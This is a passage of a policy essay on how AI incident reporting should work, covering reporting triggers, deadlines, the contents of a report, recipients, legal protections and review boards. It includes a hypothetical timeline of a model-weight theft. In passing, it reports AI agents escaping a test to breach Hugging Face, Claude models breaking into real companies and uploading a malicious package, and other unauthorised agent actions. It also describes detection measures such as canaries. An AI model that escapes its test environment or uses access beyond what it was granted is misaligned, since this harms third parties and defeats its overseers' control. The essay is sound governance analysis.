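| Unexpected behaviour | The developer did not anticipate it | Yes, if staff admit to surprise | A company that expects trouble reports less |
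| Near miss | Harm was likely but did not happen | Only if staff thought it dangerous | Companies will draw the line in different places |

Arnold and Llerena object that the state laws' deception clause requires knowledge that only the report can supply. The clause also requires several conditions to hold at once. Suppose that in the first week after an incident, staff can confirm each of three conditions half the time, independently of the others. They can then confirm all three one time in eight, and at least one seven times in eight. In practice, the conditions tend to occur together, so the gap is smaller, but a law that requires any one condition will still produce far more early reports than a law that requires all of them.

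Arnold and Llerena would require a report for deception or loss of control, but other events could also require one. In general, they would choose events by how much each would change what the government or the public believes about the risks. They suggest unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. They would reserve the narrow definitions in today's laws for duties that demand much more work.

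This test works well for the officials who write the rules, but poorly for an engineer on call at night. The OpenAI staff who let testing continue after June's alert presumably didn't think the alert would change anybody's view of the risks. Officials could turn the test into a list of events that staff can recognise without judging their importance, such as an agent connecting to an outside machine from a closed test, an agent using a login that nobody gave it, or someone copying model weights to an unapproved place. In their October 2026 practices for handling incidents, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA recommend planting "canaries", decoys that an agent would reach only by leaving its permitted area, according to National Law Review. An agent touching a canary would be an excellent trigger.

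Arnold and Llerena want an agency to be able to revise the scope of reporting, and they expect some kinds of event to become less important once people understand them. That should reassure companies, since regulators usually add duties without removing any.

The trigger also shouldn't depend on what caused the incident. The three agencies' definition of a control incident leaves out actions that an attacker caused. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, calls this a blind spot for the organisations affected. Mitiga sells security services to such organisations, but the complaint is fair. A hospital needs to know straight away that an agent has opened its records, whether or not an attacker caused it.

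Even a perfect rule for when developers must report would miss some incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June demonstration by University of Toronto researchers, who showed that AI models anyone can download could power a worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. If a criminal released one, the model's developer would have nothing to report. Matias and Zhang therefore want independent reporting that covers open models and agents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) likewise describes systems that take reports from users and victims as well as companies. It covers harms caused by AI systems, not attacks on them, but accepting reports from the same range of people would work for both.

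Supporters of voluntary sharing could probably accept a short compulsory list if reporting near misses stayed optional, but supporters of compulsion would want near misses on the list. Hoefer explains that a series of close calls can show what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident shows what failed once. He notes that the think tank GovAI also recommends including near misses. A workable compromise is to require reports only of the near misses that Rep. Moran's bill covers, which the developer's own safeguards did not stop, and to invite reports of the rest. Opponents of government collection would find either option easier to accept than a list of unfixed flaws, because a report that an agent reached the internet gives a thief little to use.

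### Hours, weeks or months

Arnold and Llerena propose that when quick reporting would interfere with stopping an incident, the law should require only a simple notice, followed by a thorough report once the incident ends or when officials request one. They would reserve rapid reports for a few severe incidents, and they think incidents like the Hugging Face breach could be reported on a more relaxed timetable.

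A company can take its time over the full account of a breach, but it should probably give notice early. Anthropic began searching for its own break-ins two days after OpenAI's statement, before anyone had published a full explanation of the breach. If OpenAI had waited two months to say anything, Anthropic would have started its search two months later.

The deadline for a notice should depend on whether anyone can still limit the damage. A company should have only hours to give notice if a thief is copying files, an agent is still active on somebody else's system, or a stolen login still works. The malicious package that Claude uploaded to PyPI reached 15 systems in about an hour. A few days is reasonable when the event is over but other companies may have the same fault. Near misses that the safeguards stopped and changes in how a developer uses its unreleased models can wait for a quarterly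 report. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's argument that regular reports save time and remove the temptation to rush an assessment just before a model's release.

None of these deadlines helps if the company hasn't noticed the event. TechRadar says OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took roughly four months to confirm one by its Gemini model in May. Those totals don't show how much of the delay came before discovery and how much after. Every notice should therefore say when the event happened, when the company discovered it and when it told the people affected. Hoefer counts at least these three dates in the case of the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

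First notices will often contain mistakes. If a company faces a penalty for an honest error, its lawyers will hold the notice until they have checked every word. The law should therefore punish late notices and deliberate falsehoods, and require the company to correct other mistakes as it learns more.

### What a useful report contains

A first notice can be very short. It should cover what staff saw, which systems were involved, whether the activity is still going on, who else might be exposed and whom to phone. The company can send it before it knows the cause, the attacker or the cost.

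The full account has to explain how worrying the event was. Arnold and Llerena set out questions for OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, some of them from the researcher Stephen Casper. They include:

- how hard it was for the agents to get out of their test
- what instructions and incentives the agents had
- how their safeguards differed from those on public models
- how the company detected the breach, and how long it took to detect and stop it
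- whether anyone had seen similar incidents before
- what will change before testing restarts
- whether any harm is continuing, and what the company still doesn't know.

Details about an incident can change how readers interpret it. In the break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models, according to TechRadar, the test machines had live internet access because of a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. A reader who didn't know about those instructions might conclude that Claude knew it was attacking real companies. Evaluators elsewhere also need to know about the misunderstanding over internet access so they know what to check.

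Ordinary threat intelligence needs less explanation, because every recipient can block a malicious file by its fingerprint within minutes. A model's misbehaviour often has no such fingerprint and no flaw to patch. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a May 2026 NIST workshop on AI incidents found that investigators struggle to reproduce them because AI systems can give different outputs under similar conditions.

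At Anthropic's rate of about one break-in per 23,500 test runs, an engineer at another company who repeated a test 1,000 times would have only a 4 percent chance of seeing the behaviour. A 95 percent chance would take about 70,000 runs. The behaviour may be much more common than this average in the particular tests that went wrong, which is a reason to share their exact set-up.

Other developers can use the conditions that led to the behaviour, the record of what the agent did, the safeguard that failed and, ideally, a test to run on their own models. The October practices would preserve most of this material. National Law Review's list includes logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, the model's weights and intermediate versions, and the actions the safeguards rejected. The agencies also want humans to verify the key facts and a model from a different family to cross-check them. They ask developers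 to focus voluntary reports on what the agent did without permission, why it did so, and which computers it compromised.

CISA's new reporting form serves a different purpose. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, says the form has questions on whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. An incident in which an agent submits a real visa form instead of a practice one doesn't really fit any of these categories. A company could use the form to describe the Hugging Face breach, but probably not to explain why the agents attempted it. NIST seems to recognise the problem. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering splitting its guidance into one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another for misuse, malfunctions and unintended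 actions.

To address the privacy objection, a report form can collect full test records but customer data only when a victim needs it.

### Who should hear first

The victims should hear first, because they can cancel logins, repair systems and save their own records before routine deletion removes them. The October practices recommend notifying every organisation whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through on the way to its target. Developers should also give the victims' security staff timelines and transcripts. By TechRadar's count, four developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, and about half of the incidents reached an outside party. The article's writer estimates from his own tally that the true number of incidents is above 80.

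But TechRadar points out that the agencies wrote the practices for organisations that train and test agents, and none of the victims was doing that at the time. A victim therefore has no equivalent guide and may not know what to ask for. It should not have to rely on the developer's version of events. Its own login and access records are independent evidence, since the agent didn't write them.

Other developers and contractors should be told next, but only what they need to check their own systems. Contracts could require this without a new law. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's workshop wanted stronger clauses on notification and on which vendor is responsible for what. A notification clause would help a company that shares a supplier with the victim, but not a company that has no such contract.

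*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* distinguishes between incident reporting systems run by regulators and those run by agencies without regulatory powers. A regulator can demand missing details, but companies may be more candid with a technical agency that can't fine them. In the United States, the obvious technical agency is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the Commerce Department's renamed AI testing centre.

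CAISI is not ready for the job. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says that the centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, while the Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* puts it at $15 million and the British institute's at nearly $90 million. A centre this small could read reports from six developers, but it would struggle to investigate one of them while warning the other five. Its ties to the White House would also worry anyone who fears political use of the reports. CISA has more experience of receiving reports and warning companies, but less of testing models, so the two would have to share the work.

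Sometimes a foreign government needs the information more than an American agency does. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to sign the kind of confidentiality agreement that Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows, and to draw on the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. The case for telling a treaty partner is strongest when an agent's victim is in the partner's country, as with the German wiki and the Australian health portal.

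The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Delo calls it the most concrete result of that month's summit, but notes that neither government reliably gets the information it would have to send. No federal law requires American developers to report incidents. China's government has much more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies. Many of the best technical experts there work at institutes that can't demand access to the most advanced models.

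Such a channel could still work with little information. If an American agent got into a Chinese power company by accident, the first message would need to say that the agent was American, that nobody had ordered the attack, which machines it came from and whether it had stopped. These facts could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding without revealing how the agent got out of its test. The Chinese side would have to decide whether to believe the message, which would be easier if earlier messages about smaller incidents had proved true.

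The public can wait until a notice will no longer help an attacker, but it shouldn't wait indefinitely. Arnold and Llerena observe that many of the best questions about the Hugging Face breach came from academics, sceptics and employees of rival developers working from public facts. According to a note in Hoefer's article, Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October, so the SEC's disclosure rule may soon apply to it too.

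### The coordinator proposed in 2024

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) offered an earlier answer to who should be told what. It deals mainly with reports that a model has gained a dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, whether or not anyone has misused it. Such abilities are "dual-use" because they can both threaten public safety and help defenders.

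The plan is loosely based on how researchers disclose software flaws. A "finder", such as a developer or an outside researcher, sends evidence to a coordinator inside the government, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. The coordinator passes the noteworthy reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can act on them. The public is told later, to give defenders as much time as possible. In one hypothetical example, a developer discovers before release that its model is good at hacking, and works with the government to use that ability to protect critical infrastructure.

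Anthropic's Project Glasswing later did something similar without a government coordinator, which suggests that the idea was practical.

O'Brien and colleagues also saw that vague definitions could lead companies to report too much or too little. A company that fears punishment for silence may report everything, while one that doubts its report is legally protected may send nothing. Many of the experts they interviewed had independently complained that existing definitions were too vague. They added that no agency was clearly responsible for newer risks such as deception by models, which was still largely true when OpenAI's agents escaped two years later.

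Little of the plan survives as a single system. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report on some powerful models, though O'Brien and colleagues considered it inadequate. President Trump revoked the order soon after taking office, and his AI Action Plan proposed the AI-ISAC, as SC Media's *Trump’s AI Action Plan pairs security push with regulatory rollback* reports. Gold Eagle now acts as a clearinghouse for software flaws, but not for dangerous abilities. Rep. Moran's pending bill would require reports of such abilities. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* says that the White House's Super Intelligence Force will create ways for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). Someone would still have to connect these parts, which was the coordinator's job in the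 plan.

Supporters of voluntary sharing could accept the coordinator if reporting stayed optional. Opponents would worry most about the coordinator's list of dangerous abilities, which foreign spies could use to decide which model to steal.

### What officials may do with a report

A company that sends a candid report wants to know who will read it and whether they can use it against the company. According to Mascellino, CISA can protect some voluntary reports from public release through the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information Program. That protection doesn't by itself determine what a regulator who receives a copy may do with it.

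Under Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024, a company can voluntarily tell the National Cyber Security Coordinator about an incident, and officials may use the information to help with the response and for certain other cybersecurity purposes. They generally may not use it to investigate or penalise the company for breaking a civil law. The limit also applies to agencies that receive the information from the coordinator. However, a regulator can still build a case against the company from evidence it obtains in other ways.

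The Australian limit resembles the separation between reporting and enforcement in the American electricity sector, but parliament wrote it into law. It also helps with an argument inside the Trump administration. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a liability shield for AI developers, telling them "we cannot absolve you of responsibility", according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* (Pringle, 2026). In November the administration sought a 12-month limit on liability, which Shorouk News says could be extended. An Australian-style limit would satisfy Bessent better, because it would keep the company from supplying evidence against itself by asking for help while still making it answer for the damage.

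The White House's force already mixes reporting with enforcement. NDTV reports that the force also plans a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection, with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission as members. A developer's lawyer would want a written rule that the force can't pass reports to that committee.

Developers also fear that an official who reads a report will order them to withdraw a model, as happened to Anthropic in June. Under Anthropic's draft bill, according to Baker Botts, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage. This would protect developers from a hasty order, but an escaped agent might act before the judge did.

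Anonymous summaries also offer protection, and Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine and anonymise some reports. There are so few leading developers that readers may still guess the sources. A digest could hide them better by grouping incidents by the safeguard that failed, waiting three months and leaving out the models' abilities. It would then be too old to serve as a warning, but engineers could still learn which safeguards fail most often.

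Companies need legal protection for monitoring as well as for reporting. CNA points out that CISA 2015 protects companies' defensive monitoring, which might otherwise violate wiretapping rules. If Congress let the act expire while requiring developers to watch for escapes, developers could be unsure how much monitoring was legal.

Investigations raise a similar problem. The October practices do not address attorney-client privilege, and National Law Review advises companies to put investigations and after-action reports under their lawyers' direction where appropriate. This is sensible advice for a client who may face a lawsuit, but the same practice has left many ordinary data breaches without a written report.

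### A suspected theft of model weights

In a hypothetical case, a developer keeps a model's weights in a rented data centre. A maintenance firm has logins both there and at a rival developer that rents the hall next door. At 2 a.m. on Saturday, a thief uses the firm's login to start copying 1.2 terabytes of files to an outside machine. At 50 megabytes a second, the copying will take six hours and 40 minutes.

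The table compares three systems. Under the first, the developer must notify the government within 72 hours of reasonably believing that someone has stolen model weights. Under the second, the developer may warn a sharing group and has legal protection if it does. The third has two stages. Any unexplained transfer from a place that holds weights triggers a short notice within 24 hours, and the agency that receives it must warn exposed companies within four hours. A full account follows within 30 days.

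| Hour | What happens | Duty to notify government | Voluntary sharing | Two-stage scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The copying begins | Nobody knows | Nobody knows | Nobody knows |
| 3 | The data-centre operator sees unusual traffic and phones the developer | The developer starts looking | The same | The same |
| 6 | The developer blocks the login, with 90 percent of the files gone; they may be weights or an old backup | Lawyers say it is too early to report | An analyst drafts a warning | The 24-hour deadline starts |
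| 8 | | Nothing sent | If the lawyers agree, the group gets the login's name and the outside address | Nothing sent yet |
| 9 | | | The rival blocks the login | |
| 30 | | Nothing sent | | The agency gets a five-line notice |
| 34 | | | | The agency warns the rival, and tells the developer that the address belongs to a known foreign group |
| 35 | | | | The rival blocks the login |
| 36 | The thief tries the login at the rival | It works | It fails | It fails |
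| 43 | | The thief has the rival's files too | | |
| 60 | The developer confirms that the files were weights | The 72-hour deadline starts | The government may still know nothing | The agency gets an update |
| 132 | | The government gets its report | | |

Voluntary sharing is fastest when it works, and here it protects the rival 26 hours earlier than the two-stage scheme does. But it depends on a lawyer approving it on a Saturday morning, and on the rival belonging to the group. If either condition fails, the thief gets both models. The government may never hear about the theft, in which case nobody matches the address with secret intelligence.

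The duty to notify the government fails to protect the rival, even though nobody breaks the law. Even if the lawyers had counted the deadline from hour 6, the report would not have been due until hour 78, about 35 hours after the second theft was complete. The report could have helped the rival only if it had arrived much earlier and the agency had passed it on.

The two-stage scheme succeeds with only an hour to spare, and only because the agency has a deadline too. If the agency had taken six hours to pass on the warning, the thief's login would have worked. A law could reduce this risk by protecting an analyst who warns other companies immediately, while keeping the 24-hour notice as a backstop. O'Brien and colleagues similarly meant their scheme as a minimum that would leave other forms of sharing in place.

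The drawback of early notice is false alarms. If the files had been an old backup of no value, the developer would have withdrawn its notice on Monday. Suppose each of six developers sent ten such notices a year, and nine in ten proved harmless. The agency would receive 60 notices, a little more than one a week, and six of them would be real. A small team could manage that, provided it warned other companies only when they had something specific to check. A thief who broke into the agency would find names and addresses but not how to reach the weights, because the early notice would leave that out.

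### Investigating afterwards

Neither the notice nor the developer's account would fully explain why one maintenance login opened two companies' storage. The developer, the operator and the maintenance firm would each have a reason to blame the others. In a serious case, an independent investigator could compare their records.

Between 2022 and early 2025, the United States had a body for this, the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members came from federal agencies and private companies. Its best-known report dealt with Chinese state-backed hackers who broke into Microsoft's cloud in 2023 and read US government emails. The board blamed "a cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors". Egan and Nie report that Microsoft accepted responsibility and said it was working to adopt all 16 recommendations that applied to it.

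That is good evidence that a public investigation can get a large company to promise changes. The board had few resources, only part-time members and no power to demand evidence. Microsoft may have cooperated partly because the government is an important customer. The Trump administration dissolved the board as part of a wider effort aimed at "eliminating the misuse of resources".

Egan and Nie propose an AI Security Review Board to fill the gap. It would have full-time members from government, industry and civil society, subpoena power and its own funding. It would investigate AI's role in real incidents, starting with cyberattacks, and publish its findings. After the Hugging Face breach, such a board could have used subpoenas to ask about the warnings of May and June, which the outside reviewers did not cover.

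Finding members would be harder for this board than for the old one. Most people who understand frontier models work or have worked for a frontier developer, so an industry member would often be judging a rival or a former employer. The board could let such members explain the technology but not vote on its findings.

An AI board would also have to choose between blaming companies and learning from them. The criticism of Microsoft worked because it was public and named the company. Australia's new Cyber Incident Review Board, which Egan and Nie say the American board inspired, takes a no-fault approach. American air-crash investigators combine the two to some extent, since they publish a probable cause but courts can't admit their reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. An AI board could do the same. Companies that spoke candidly would then still risk embarrassment, but plaintiffs couldn't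 use the board's report as evidence against them.

Delay would be another problem. The report on Microsoft came out about nine months after the company disclosed the intrusion. If the length of task that agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will more than quadruple in that time. The board should publish interim findings within weeks and the full history later.

Private investigation of AI incidents might not require an act of Congress. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier developers jointly own an insurer, which would enforce standards and have members review one another's incidents. Each member would have a reason to ask hard questions because its own money would be at stake in the others' mistakes. But the victims would own no share of the insurer, and the members might all prefer to keep some of the answers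 private.
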